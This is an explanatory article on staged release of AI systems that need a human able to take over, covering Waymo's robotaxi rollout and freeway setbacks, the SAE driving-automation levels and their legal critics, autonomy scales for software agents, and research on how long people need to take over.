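# Staged release of AI systems that require a human able to take over

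## What it means to release an AI system with a human able to take over

Staged release with human takeover introduces an AI system in steps. At first, the system does the work while a person stands ready to take control. Later, that person watches less, watches remotely, or is no longer there, and the system has to deal with its own failures. Most of the law and data on this method come from self-driving vehicles. A pilot program in Utah applies it to an AI system that renews prescriptions, and companies have begun to apply it to software agents, which are programs that carry out whole tasks on a computer rather than answer single questions.

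### A robotaxi in Phoenix

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, began carrying a small group of early riders in the eastern suburbs of Phoenix in 2017. An employee, called a safety driver, sat at the wheel and took over when the software made a mistake. According to Waymo (2022), public rides with nobody at the wheel began in 2020. If one of these cars got stuck, help had to come from staff over a data link or from a roadside crew that travelled to the car and could drive it away by hand.

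When Waymo expanded into Downtown Phoenix, it temporarily brought back safety drivers, whom it calls "specialists". It planned for its own employees to ride with them before members of the public did. Waymo's *From surface streets to freeways, safely expanding our rider-only testing* (2024) announced driverless trips on Phoenix freeways, again with employees as the first passengers. Axios' *Waymo to begin offering freeway rides in self-driving cars* (2025) reported that some paying riders got freeway trips in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025.

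A year later, on 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, six days after three of them drove into a construction zone. The order did not apply in Arizona, but Waymo also suspended freeway rides in Phoenix and its other markets. Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). The cars still carry passengers on city streets without a human driver.

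### The working vocabulary

The table lists the terms for such a ladder. Two of the examples from outside driving, the power utility and the warehouse robot, come from Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy that writes about AI in physical machines. The others are illustrations.

| Term | Meaning | On the road | Elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attendant | A person whom the rules require to be available to take over, on the spot or remotely | The safety driver in a test car | A surgeon who stands beside a surgical robot |
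| Fallback | What happens when the system cannot go on | The safety driver takes the wheel, or the car pulls over by itself | A power utility's control system reverts to manual operation |
| Takeover request | The system's signal that the attendant must assume control (UK law: "transition demand") | A chime and a message on the dashboard | A software agent halts and asks its user to complete a payment |
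| Safe state | A condition in which the system can stop without causing harm (driving standards: "minimal risk condition") | The car stands on the shoulder with its hazard lights on | A robot arm holds still, away from people |
| Operating domain | The conditions in which the system may work | City streets inside a mapped area, but no freeways | Mapped warehouse aisles, but no loading docks |
| Tier | A level on an autonomy scale, set by how system and human divide the work | The car does all the driving in its domain and handles its own failures | An agent works alone but asks its user to approve risky steps |
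| Stage | A tier together with an operating domain, a permitted scale and an attendant requirement | Fifty cars that drive themselves downtown, each with a safety driver | A program that renews twenty listed drugs for 500 patients while a doctor checks every renewal |
| Promotion | A move to a stage with less human fallback | The safety driver leaves the car | The doctor checks one renewal in ten |
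| Demotion | A move back to more human fallback or a narrower domain | Waymo's cars lose the freeways | An agent loses the right to send e-mail without approval |

A system can request a takeover only if it detects its own problem. The fault behind Waymo's freeway problem is different because a car may enter a closed lane and keep driving in it, as the company told Reuters in The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. An attendant therefore has to answer requests and also catch the errors that produce no request. A safety driver watching the road can do both, but a remote worker who looks at a car only when it requests help can only answer requests.

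The safe state depends on the setting. Pulling over works on a quiet street but much less well in the middle lane of a freeway, so each new kind of road needs its own plan for where to stop. In medicine, stopping can itself do harm, because a patient whose prescription renewal is waiting in a queue may run out of the drug.

A release stage applies to a particular vehicle in a particular place, and a company can be at several stages at once. In the summer of 2026, Waymo was preparing to take the specialists out of its cars in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver (Waymo, 2026). In the same weeks, it began driving a new model, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, with a specialist present, so "driverless" did not describe all of Waymo's cars.

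### Four things that can change

A developer can widen a release along four dimensions. The system can do more of the work itself (autonomy), operate in more conditions (operating domain), run in more copies (number of units), or run with its attendant further away (closeness).

Growth in the operating domain is the easiest kind to see on its own. KALW's *Waymo expands service in South Bay* (2026) reported that Waymo enlarged its Bay Area territory to 350 square miles on 3 November 2026, adding a transit centre in East San Jose, a shopping mall and parts of Los Gatos and Monte Sereno. The cars already drove without anyone at the wheel. Regulators can record a domain as a map. For example, a Waymo filing with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) shades the area that the DMV added on 21 November 2025.

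The number of units released affects both the risk and the evidence about it. Suppose a fault occurs once in a million miles. Ten cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year will encounter it about once in two years, and their owner may well believe that it does not exist. A thousand such cars will encounter it about once a week. Copies of one program also tend to fail in the same way, unlike a thousand separate human drivers. Dnistran reports in *Waymo Pulls Its Robotaxis Off All U.S. Highways After California Ban* that Waymo's June 2026 recall of its fifth-generation cars, over the risk that they would drive into closed freeway lanes, covered 3,871 vehicles.

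A system's autonomy and a human's closeness to the controls usually change together, but they can vary separately. When the safety driver leaves the car, the nearest human is miles away, and the car must also bring itself to a safe state. A car built to handle its own failures can still carry a safety driver, though. Waymo's freeway testing has roughly gone back to this arrangement, with the system driving and a human within reach of the wheel.

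Changing two dimensions of a release at once makes the results hard to interpret. Suppose a fleet with safety drivers has two incidents per million miles on city streets. Its owner removes the drivers and expands to freeways in the same week, and the rate rises to five. The drivers may have been catching errors that nobody catches now, or freeways may be harder for the software. It is also possible that each change is harmless alone and only the combination causes more incidents. The new rate fits all three explanations, but the first calls for bringing back every driver, the second for leaving the freeways, and the third for putting drivers back on freeways only. To choose, the owner needs incident rates for the two combinations it skipped, freeways with drivers and city streets without them.

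Waymo ran driverless cars and drove on freeways separately before combining the two. Its 2024 announcement cites years of driverless operation on public roads in California and Arizona, and millions of miles driven on freeways by cars and heavy trucks with a specialist present. Starting with each separately is the right order, though it cannot rule out a fault that appears only in combination. Waymo's executives told Axios that they had spent more than a year testing on freeways, with employees and their guests on board, before the public launch. The company still paused freeway service in May 2026, partly because cars had tried to drive through construction sites. It recalled the fleet in June, returned to freeways in July and lost access to California's freeways in November. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) describes this sequence.

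Other launches have combined several changes. In November 2025, Waymo announced its freeway launch together with an extension of the service to San Jose and its airport. This need not lose much information, because a company can sort its trips by road and city afterwards. The changes in San Antonio are harder to separate. Waymo paused its service there over flooding, updated its software to detect floodwater, resumed in September 2026, and in October opened the service to every rider and introduced its newest vehicle, the Ojai, according to KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026). If incidents there rise or fall over the following months, the software, the vehicle or the larger number of trips could be the cause.

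Strict discipline also slows release. Four dimensions with three settings each give 81 possible stages. A developer who moves one dimension by one setting at a time still needs eight changes to get from the most cautious stage to the least, with a period of observation after each, so commercial pressure to combine changes is understandable.

### Staging by access

In another kind of staged release, the developer controls who may use the system. The developer of a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its time, can open it first to a few chosen organisations and later to ordinary subscribers. The model may work just as independently for both groups, with nobody standing by to take over.

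Robotaxi companies use both methods, often on the same day. *Waymo begins fully autonomous testing in Detroit, other northern cities* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Waymo took the specialists out of its test cars in Detroit, after months of driving with them on board, and said that only its employees would get rides at first. Waymo's *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025) describes a similar plan for the freeway launch a year earlier, which started with some of the public and was to include more people later.

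Limiting access keeps the number of trips down and gives the company passengers who will report faults, but it does much less for people outside the car. A pedestrian in Corktown, one of the Detroit neighbourhoods where the cars now drive, did not join a test programme and shares the street with them whether the passenger is an employee or a tourist. That pedestrian's safety depends on whether someone or something catches the car's mistakes.

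### Where the scale came from

Automation was graded in levels before self-driving cars existed. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, and set out ten levels of automation. At level 1 the human does everything. At level 5 the computer chooses an action and carries it out if the human approves. At level 6 it tells the human in time to stop the action, and goes ahead unless stopped. At level 10 the computer does the whole job and decides whether to tell anyone. Silence from the human therefore counts as refusal at level 5 and consent at level 6, and much of the later argument about attendants depends on this difference.

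Sheridan and Verplank meant the levels of automation as a range of design options, not as stages for a product to move through. They thought full autonomy was out of reach for the undersea work of their day, so their scheme gave the human a permanent role alongside the machine. Handing control back to the human was already a problem. An experimental robot arm at MIT in the late 1970s had a separate "takeover" state because the operator's hand control and the distant arm could be in different positions when the operator wanted to step in.

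In *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) trace the development of these scales from the 1978 scale through the driving levels of the engineering society SAE to present-day scales for software agents. They adopt an agent scale with five levels, named after the user's remaining role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer. All these scales measure how work is divided between human and machine. A level doesn't specify how many copies are running or how far away the human is, so a permit has to specify both separately.

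### Three questions

Every stage with an attendant rests on the assumption that a person who has been doing almost nothing can act well at short notice. This worry is decades old. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) observed that automation was creating jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

In Detroit, Waymo says it will carry the public once it has "properly validated" its technology, which leaves open what evidence would justify removing the human and who must be convinced. California requires companies to test with a safety driver, and then without one, before they apply for commercial deployment, but the closed-lane fault still occurred on the state's freeways after Waymo had completed these phases in order. The DMV says the freeway ban will stay until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. As of 20 November 2026,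 the company was still working on the remedy.

Another question is who pays when the system fails. Police in San Bruno, California, once pulled over a driverless car for an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket, because state law recognized no driver to give it to. Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules* recounts the stop and reports that the state's new rules let an officer send a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer instead. The notice deals with the traffic violation but does not settle who compensates a person injured by the car.

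## How autonomy tiers are defined

Carmakers, regulators and journalists usually describe a self-driving feature by a level from 0 to 5. The levels come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known to engineers as J3016. SAE issued the first version in 2014, taking most of the scale from Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute and adding a level for full automation at the top.

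The definitions below follow SAE's April 2021 edition, which replaced the June 2018 edition. A rule that cites the levels should also cite the edition, because SAE has changed what some terms cover. In earlier editions, the category of vehicles built to run without a driver included only Levels 4 and 5. The 2021 edition also includes Level 3 vehicles with a remote attendant.

### Levels 0 to 5

The levels differ mainly in who steers and controls the speed, who watches the surroundings and responds to them, and who provides the fallback. The operating domain separates Level 4 from Level 5.

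| Level | SAE's name | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Operating domain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system share them | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | Attendant | Limited |
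| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Any road and conditions a typically skilled driver could manage |

Only sustained automation counts toward a car's level. Automatic emergency braking acts briefly and doesn't change the driver's job, so a car with no other automation is at Level 0. Ordinary cruise control is also at Level 0, because it holds a speed without responding to the car in front. Adaptive cruise control, which does respond to the car in front, is at Level 1.

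A level describes a feature, not a whole car. One car can have adaptive cruise control at Level 1, a highway assistant at Level 2, a traffic-jam feature at Level 3 and automated valet parking at Level 4, so the level in use at any moment depends on which feature is on.

SAE International also warns against reading the numbers as a ranking or an order of deployment. Shuttles on fenced-off airport tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 car in mixed traffic and bad weather needs far more capable technology. A company can therefore reach a higher level by choosing an easier domain, and "Level 4" is little evidence of how good a system is unless the domain is also given.

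### Where the human may stop watching

At SAE Level 2, the human is still the driver, even while the car steers itself. The driver must watch both the road and the automated feature, and correct the feature whether or not a warning sounds. At Level 3, the system watches the road. SAE calls the human at this level a "fallback-ready user", who must take over on request but doesn't have to supervise until then.

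SAE distinguishes monitoring from "receptivity", using the example of a fire alarm, which people can notice without watching it. A Level 3 attendant has to be receptive to takeover requests and to obvious faults in the vehicle. If a front tyre bursts, the attendant should feel the car pull to one side and take over, even without a request, but the attendant isn't expected to notice if the glass drops out of a side mirror.

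The boundary between Level 2 and Level 3 matters most for errors that produce no takeover request, such as driving into a closed freeway lane. A Level 2 driver has a duty to notice the closure and intervene. At Level 3, noticing it is the system's job, so an attendant who misses it while looking at a phone has not neglected a duty, and no other human is responsible for catching the mistake.

SAE's definition of Level 3 gives no exact times for a takeover. The system must be able to keep driving for "at least several seconds" after a takeover request, and the request must leave the attendant enough time to respond appropriately. The level also does not depend on whether the attendant is ready. An attendant who has fallen asleep in the driver's seat still counts as the fallback-ready user of a Level 3 feature.

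### Where the human may stop waiting

At Level 4 the system provides its own fallback, reaching a safe state without human help. Everyone on board is a passenger and may sleep. A car nearing the end of a freeway can alert the person in the driver's seat to drive the rest of the way, but if that person stays asleep, the car has to stop safely by itself. A Level 4 car may also delay handing over control, for instance in a tight curve, whereas a Level 3 car has to give up control as soon as the person in the driver's seat requests it.

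A Level 4 system must be able to bring the car to a safe stop without human help whenever the need arises. Some Level 3 features can pull over by themselves, but only when the road has a clear shoulder. SAE International keeps these at Level 3 and rejects descriptions such as "partial Level 4". A feature that occasionally relies on a remote human to perform the fallback is also Level 3. A remote worker who looks through a stopped car's cameras and tells it that the object ahead is an empty bag does not lower the level, because the car still does all the driving.

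SAE classifies a feature by what the manufacturer intends the finished product to do, so a test car designed for Level 4 is at Level 4 even while an employee supervises it as a safety driver. Waymo's cars, for example, can have the same level with or without a specialist at the wheel.

### What counts as a safe state

The line between Levels 3 and 4 depends on the meaning of "minimal risk condition", which SAE defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. At Level 4, its form may vary with the failure, the domain and the circumstances, and it may simply mean stopping in the current lane.

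Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who writes for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, argues that this makes the definition of Level 4 circular. If the safe state is whatever the system can achieve at the time, every system that can stop at all achieves it. A car that can stop only in its own lane would then qualify for Level 4, and Level 3 would cease to exist. Yet the standard example of a Level 3 feature stops the car when the attendant does not respond, but does not reliably get it to the shoulder.

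Smith proposes two terms. The *attainable* condition is the best that the automated system can do given its own limits, the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings. The *expected* condition is what it should do given the vehicle and the surroundings only, so weaknesses in the automated system are no excuse. He tests the distinction on three cases:

- A driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic and the car cannot reach the shoulder. Stopping in the lane is both attainable and expected.
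- A blizzard or a crash blocks a narrow road for every vehicle. Stopping in the lane is again both.
- A collision with a deer destroys sensors, and the system can no longer tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear. Stopping in the lane is the best it can do, but the expected condition is a stop on the shoulder, so the system has failed.

From this he derives a minimum requirement that the vehicle stop outside active traffic lanes unless the surroundings, or something in the vehicle other than its automated system, prevent it. The human must meet this requirement at Level 3, and the system must meet it at Level 4.

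J3016 gives Smith some support. SAE describes Level 3 features that can reach a minimal risk condition only where there is a shoulder. That makes sense only if stopping in the lane does not count as a minimal risk condition, since a working car can nearly always do that. SAE also has a separate term, "failure mitigation strategy", for the controlled stop a Level 3 vehicle makes in its lane when the attendant does not respond.

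Smith concedes that under his proposal it can be hard to decide where the automated system ends and the rest of the vehicle begins. A brake actuator could belong to either, particularly in a vehicle built for automation from the start. But SAE already draws this line when it assigns failure mitigation to the vehicle, so the proposal only makes an existing problem more important. A regulator could adopt the floor without waiting for SAE.

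### Using the levels as law

SAE calls its levels "descriptive and informative, rather than normative", and technical rather than legal, so they impose no requirements. SAE says that failing to meet the definition of Level 4 does not mean a feature is unsafe or non-compliant.

Lawmakers who treat the levels as safety grades will struggle to confirm a car's level, because the manufacturer assigns it and SAE International says that no complete set of tests can conclusively verify it. If a state lets Level 4 cars run without an attendant and requires nothing else, the manufacturer's statement about its own design decides whether a human has to be there, and inspectors have no measurement to check it against.

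Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on automated vehicle safety, has written that no government should put the J3016 levels into its safety regulations. Koopman (2024), in *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation*, notes that safety is outside J3016's declared scope. In a 2022 post, he gave the example of a Level 2 feature meant for divided highways, which can still be allowed to switch on elsewhere because J3016 makes such a restriction optional at that level. He also thought that a Level 3 car that met only the requirements of J3016 would almost certainly be unsafe. In his view, the system must recognise nearly every situation it cannot handle and keep the car reasonably safe for as long as the human takes to respond.

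Regulators can write rules for automated driving without using the SAE levels. Koopman points to UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping and lets drivers take their eyes off the road in slow traffic, but doesn't mention the levels. He says the main safety plan in traffic jams is for the car to drive slowly enough to stop before hitting anything.

### The Level 2 loophole and "Level 2+"

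The "Level 2 loophole" exists because manufacturers choose the level of their own systems. If a state requires a permit and trained safety drivers for any test at Level 3 or above, a company could avoid both requirements by installing unfinished robotaxi software in customers' cars and calling it Level 2. Each customer is then the driver by definition and has to catch the software's mistakes without training. In his 2022 post, Koopman included abusing Level 2 labels to evade regulation among the tactics he expected from the industry. He considered supervising a driver-assistance feature a completely different job from being an untrained test driver.

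Under J3016, the intended product determines the level, so a company cannot call a Level 4 prototype Level 2 merely because a human supervises it. But outsiders can't easily establish what a company intends. The company can say that the feature it sells today is a finished Level 2 product and that anything more capable will be a later product. Smith hopes, in his post for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, that a future edition of J3016 will distinguish the level a feature is intended to reach from the level at which it functions, and he expects the difference to matter in law.

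Koopman proposes classifying features by their behaviour instead. A feature that keeps to one road would stay at Level 2, even if it changes lanes. Once it can turn at an intersection or take a freeway ramp, it would be "Level 2+", and lawmakers would regulate it together with Level 3. His main example is Tesla's Full Self-Driving. He reasons that drivers stop paying attention when they no longer steer, and more so as the automation improves. A driver may go many miles without seeing an error and then have to react at once. At an intersection, the driver also has to guess whether the car is about to pull out in front of oncoming traffic, and once it moves there may be no time to brake.

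One reply draws on SAE's own document, in which SAE rules out fractional and qualified levels because they blur the division of roles. By that standard, the roles do not change at the intersection, because the human is responsible for watching the road both before and during the turn. Koopman answers that giving people a duty does not make them able to perform it. He is also less concerned with SAE's document than with bills in Congress and the state legislatures that use the levels anyway, and he would be willing to drop the levels altogether.

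Another objection is to where the line is drawn. A feature that only drives on a straight freeway stays at Level 2, although hours of such driving should be among the worst cases if boredom is the danger. Crash data cannot yet show where the line belongs. Koopman pointed out in 2022 that US regulators collected reports of some crashes but not the number of miles driven, so nobody could calculate reliable crash rates from public data. This undermines manufacturers' claims that Level 2 makes driving safer, but it also leaves his claim that Level 2+ is worse dependent on what psychologists and engineers know about attention. The proposal's practical advantage is that an inspector can determine a feature's level on a test drive, without having to know the manufacturer's intentions.

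### Three scales for software agents

Software agents have no equivalent of the steering wheel that a driver uses to take over, and people disagree about what an agent is. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes how researchers and companies use the word for quite different systems. It cites a study by Shome and colleagues in which some users misunderstood when they needed to take over. Three groups have proposed levels for agents, each based on a different idea.

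**The user's role.** Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. They treat this as the developer's choice, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent can have low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a program that can only do arithmetic can have high autonomy if it runs all day unsupervised. They illustrate the levels with one agent that researches the economic impact of generative AI:

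| Level | User's role | How the work divides | What the user can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and the agent helps when invoked, for example by summarising a report | Keep full control of the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks, often in parallel | Edit the plan and take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and works, and consults the user on direction | Comment, pause the agent and request changes, perhaps with no way to take over |
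| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it meets an obstacle or a consequential action | Supply passwords, approve or reject |
| 5 | Observer | The agent makes every decision | Read the logs and use an emergency off-switch |

The user's ability to take over therefore disappears about halfway up the agent scale. A Level 3 car depends on a human who can take the wheel, while the user of a Level 3 agent may only be able to pause it and send instructions. Feng and colleagues also allow the "user" to be an AI agent, so one program could approve another's actions at Level 4 with no human involved. A rule meant to keep a person available has to require a human approver.

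They also propose a way to measure the level, which SAE considers impossible for cars. An evaluator runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help, then adds approvals, then advice, and so on until the agent reaches a chosen success rate. The agent's level is based on the least human involvement it needs to reach that rate, and a third party could use the result when certifying the agent. But the method has trouble separating design from ability. An agent that stalls because its developer makes it wait for approval and one that fails because it needs help with the task would both be rated below Level 5.

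*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief by Lisa Soder, Julia Smakman and two co-authors for the European think tank Interface, sorts AI agents into five levels to help courts decide how much care to expect from users and developers. It borrows from Britain's law on automated vehicles. The levels depend on how broad the agent's functions are, whether the user or the system decides when and how it acts, and which tools and environments it can reach. Agents at Levels 1 and 2 do a few narrow tasks under substantial oversight. At Levels 3 and 4 the agent decides more, with control points such as approval of plans or sign-off for payments. An agent at Level 5 pursues open-ended goals with very open access and little opportunity for oversight.

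These criteria describe what could go wrong better than the user's role alone does, since an agent with access to the whole web can do more damage than one confined to a company calendar. But a system can rate high on one criterion and low on another, and a single number then doesn't show the reason for the rating. SAE acknowledges a similar problem with its own levels. It says that the human's role and the operating domain are independent, that the levels combine them for simplicity, and that an accurate description of most features has to give both. Interface concedes that making its own levels measurable is a key challenge.

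**Permission.** Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, give every agent two ratings. All of them work for ExxonMobil, which has to approve agents for uses ranging from office data to oil wells. The capability level, C1 to C5, describes what a system can do. The Allowed Autonomy Level, A1 to A5, describes what the organisation lets it do:

- **A1, "hands on":** a person calls the agent for each small task.
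- **A2, "instructions on":** the agent gives advice, and people carry out every action.
- **A3, "eyes on":** the agent acts under supervision. A person approves its actions, or the actions are reversible, or there is some other way to limit the harm.
- **A4, "mind on":** people set goals and limits in advance and do not approve individual steps, some of which may be irreversible.
- **A5, "mind off":** people set policies, and the agent runs operations within them.

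Reviewers first rate a system's capability, and that rating caps its permission level, so a C3 system can have A3 at most. They then ask whether the risk is acceptable at that level and move down until it is. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the developers have to redesign the system.

Zheng and colleagues describe two systems that the company holds one level below the cap. The first finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can plan and complete the whole job (C4), but a badly chosen repair can corrupt other data, so a person approves the consequential steps (A3). The second helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could act under supervision (C3) but only advises (A2), partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well.

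Separating the ratings suits staged release, because the company can promote or demote an agent without assessing its capability again. The evidence that the scheme works is thin so far, because both examples come from the company that designed it and the paper gives no incident rates. The researchers leave for later work the question of whether different reviewers would assign the same level.

### One purchasing agent on three scales

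Suppose an office manager tells an agent to keep the printers supplied. Every morning the agent checks the stock, compares prices across the open web and uses a company card to order what is missing. It places orders of up to $200 by itself and waits for the manager's approval on larger ones. The manager can also read a log of all orders and switch the agent off.

On Feng and colleagues' scale, this is a Level 4 agent because the manager is an approver whom it contacts only when something needs approval. On Interface's scale, the narrow task of buying printer supplies suggests Level 2, but the agent's freedom to decide when and how to buy and to browse the open web suggests Level 4. Zheng and colleagues would probably rate its capability at C4. Its permission is A4 for small orders, which nobody approves, and A3 for large ones.

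Small changes to the arrangement show what each scale responds to.

| Version of the agent | Feng and colleagues | Interface | Zheng and colleagues, permission only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As described | 4 | 2 by scope, 4 by control and access | A4 for small orders, A3 for large |
| The manager approves every order | 4 | 2 by scope, 3 or 4 by control, 4 by access | A3 |
| The manager reviews small orders daily and can cancel them free of charge | 4 | 2 by scope, 4 by control and access | A3 |
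| The agent may buy only from three approved suppliers | 4 | 2 by scope and access, 4 by control | A4 for small orders, A3 for large |

Every row has the same rating on the user-role scale, because a manager who approves every order and one who approves one in fifty are both approvers. Yet moving from the first arrangement to the second is the kind of promotion that a staged release consists of. The permission scale distinguishes the two, but its levels also depend on the supplier's cancellation policy, so a change in that policy could move the agent from A3 to A4 without any change to its software. Limiting the suppliers affects only the Interface rating, although it may be the cheapest way for the firm to reduce the risk.

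The same number means different things on different scales, so a contract that permits "Level 4 autonomy" has to name the scale. A Level 4 car needs no human to take over, a Level 4 agent in the user-role scheme still needs a human or another program to approve some actions, and an A4 agent acts without approval of individual steps.

### What an enforceable tier must state

To enforce a tier, an inspector must be able to tell when someone has broken it. None of these scales is enough on its own, because each leaves open at least part of what the human must do, how much time the human has, where the system may operate, or how it must stop.

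A tier should define **the human's duty** as behaviour that somebody can observe. "Supervises" could mean watching every action, answering requests or reading a log at the end of the week. For a car, the rule has to specify whether the attendant may look away from the road, and how the car checks this. Koopman considers a camera that tracks the driver's gaze much more effective than a sensor that detects hands on the wheel.

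**The time allowed** for a human to take over needs to be stated as a number. SAE's "several seconds" has no upper limit, and Koopman suggests that a driver may need 10 seconds, 30 seconds or sometimes longer to re-engage. The rule also has to specify what happens when the time runs out, including whether an agent awaiting approval should treat silence as refusal or consent.

**The operating domain** must be defined so that the system can check it and an outsider can verify it, and the system must be required to stay inside it. SAE International expects features at Levels 3 and 4 to enforce their own limits, but it also lets the system determine when a passing change, such as rain or faded lane markings, calls for the fallback. A regulator who wants the cars off the road in heavy rain has to specify a rainfall threshold.

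The safe state needs a minimum standard that stays the same even when a system is badly designed, such as Smith's rule about stopping outside active lanes. Agents also need a minimum standard, because stopping partway through a task can leave an order paid for but not confirmed.

The firm could write down these conditions for the purchasing agent. The office manager or a named deputy approves or rejects every order above $200 by noon on the next working day. The agent buys only printer supplies, only from three listed suppliers, and spends at most $1,000 a month. If no decision arrives in time, the agent saves the cart without placing the order and notifies the manager. If a payment fails partway, the agent does not retry and reports what it has already paid. An auditor could check each condition against the agent's log and the card statement.

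## Whether the person at the controls can take over in time

A takeover works only if the person needs less time than the system gives them. A rule can allow ten seconds without any evidence that people can take over that quickly. Researchers have measured how long people need in more than a hundred experiments, nearly all in driving simulators. They know much less about how long someone needs after watching a car drive well for weeks and no longer expecting trouble.

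### The steps of a takeover

Suppose a Level 3 car is driving at 70 mph while its attendant reads a newspaper. The system detects that it is approaching one of its limits and issues a takeover request. The attendant has to notice the request, look up, work out what is happening, put down the newspaper, get hands and feet to the controls, brake or steer, and then steady the car.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) defines take-over time as the interval between the request, or the appearance of the hazard, and the driver's first intervention. Many experimenters count a 2-degree turn of the steering wheel or a 10% press of the brake pedal as an intervention. Published take-over times therefore leave out the time the driver still needs to bring the car under stable control.

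The time available to take over is called the time budget, and it depends on how early the system detects a situation it can't handle. At 70 mph a car covers about 31 metres a second, so a sensor that picks up an obstacle 100 metres ahead leaves just over three seconds. To give ten seconds' warning, the system would have to detect the problem more than 300 metres ahead. A car can easily do that when it is approaching the end of its mapped area, but not when debris falls off the truck in front.

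Six carmakers, including Ford, Toyota and Mercedes-Benz, worked on these requirements in a joint project that began in 2013. Tellis presents their safety principles in *CAMP Automated Vehicle Research (AVR) Project Deliverables*. Like SAE's definition of Level 3, the principles require the system to ask the driver to take over in good time and to keep control for a limited period afterwards. Tellis concedes that an interface that can bring back a driver who has stopped watching "requires invention".

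If the system makes an error without issuing a takeover request, the time budget starts when a human could first see the problem, and only someone watching the road can use it.

### What the experiments measured

In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) studied ordinary handovers, such as leaving a highway, because earlier work had concentrated on emergencies. Their 26 drivers either read a newspaper or monitored the system until it prompted them to take control. Those who were reading took longer, and their times varied more. Eureka Magazine's *takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety* reports that the drivers, aged 20 to 52, needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control at a simulated 70 mph. A car at that speed travels half a mile in 25.7 seconds. According to the University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial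 to safety* (2017), the researchers advised designers to plan for the whole range of times, not just the average.

Nobody in that experiment was in a hurry, so the slowest times may show how long people chose to take. The meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, which covers 129 studies published up to 2018 with 4,556 participants, supports this reading. It finds that people take longer when they have more time. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, while the slowest average, 19.8 seconds, came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown.

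The researchers also fitted a statistical model to separate the influences on take-over time. In the baseline case, the situation is urgent, the automation is Level 3 or above, the request is audible, and there is no other traffic. The driver has empty hands and is looking at something other than the road.

| Situation | Estimated average take-over time |
| --- | --- |
| Baseline | 2.15 seconds |
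| The situation is not urgent | 3.43 seconds |
| The driver is holding a device | 2.71 seconds |
| The request makes no sound | 2.66 seconds |
| The driver has to consider other traffic | 2.58 seconds |
| The driver has no visual task | 1.95 seconds |
| The request also vibrates | 1.80 seconds |
| The car is at Level 2 | 1.62 seconds |

The averages leave out participants who never responded, the people a safety rule is most concerned with, so they may make a four-second warning look more generous than it is. Only five of the studies used a real car. Most of the studies also tested the same people in more than one condition, and people responded about a second faster the second time they took over. An owner who has not had to take over for months is more like a participant on the first attempt than on the second.

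Drivers can respond quickly but badly. In some of the experiments, drivers with little time braked or steered dangerously hard. Crashes also come from the slowest responses, and an average gives little information about those. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with slower averages also had more spread (a correlation of 0.82), so anything that slows the typical driver probably slows the slowest drivers even more. They warn that their analysis cannot determine what time budget is safe. The sample is also too small for that. Even if all 4,556 participants had taken over successfully, the result would be compatible with a failure rate of about 1 in 1,500. At that rate, a fleet that needs help thousands of times a day would have several failures daily.

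### Watching a machine that rarely fails

Experiments on take-over time mostly test whether people can respond to a signal. A safety driver or a Level 2 driver also has to notice problems without a signal, for hours at a time.

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes why operators of automated industrial plants and aircraft have difficulty taking over. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator the tasks that were too hard to automate. The operator loses practice at manual control, yet has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal operation. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies from the 1940s and 1950s in which even motivated people could not watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. An alarm can relieve the operator of watching, but then somebody has to notice when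 the alarm fails.

This is harder in a car in one respect, because a driver has seconds to diagnose a fault and a plant operator usually has minutes. It is also easier, since a driver can see the road directly and most adults already know how to brake. The meta-analysis can't be used to determine whether taking over is harder or easier overall during a long drive, because too few of the studies recorded how long people had been driving with automation or how drowsy they were.

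How rarely people have to take over affects their attention as well as their skill. Participants who could anticipate a takeover, for instance from the weather or a regular schedule, responded about half a second faster, though only a handful of studies tested this. Drivers can't anticipate a takeover in a car that almost never needs one. People who approve a software agent's actions all day have a related problem, because nearly every action they approve is harmless.

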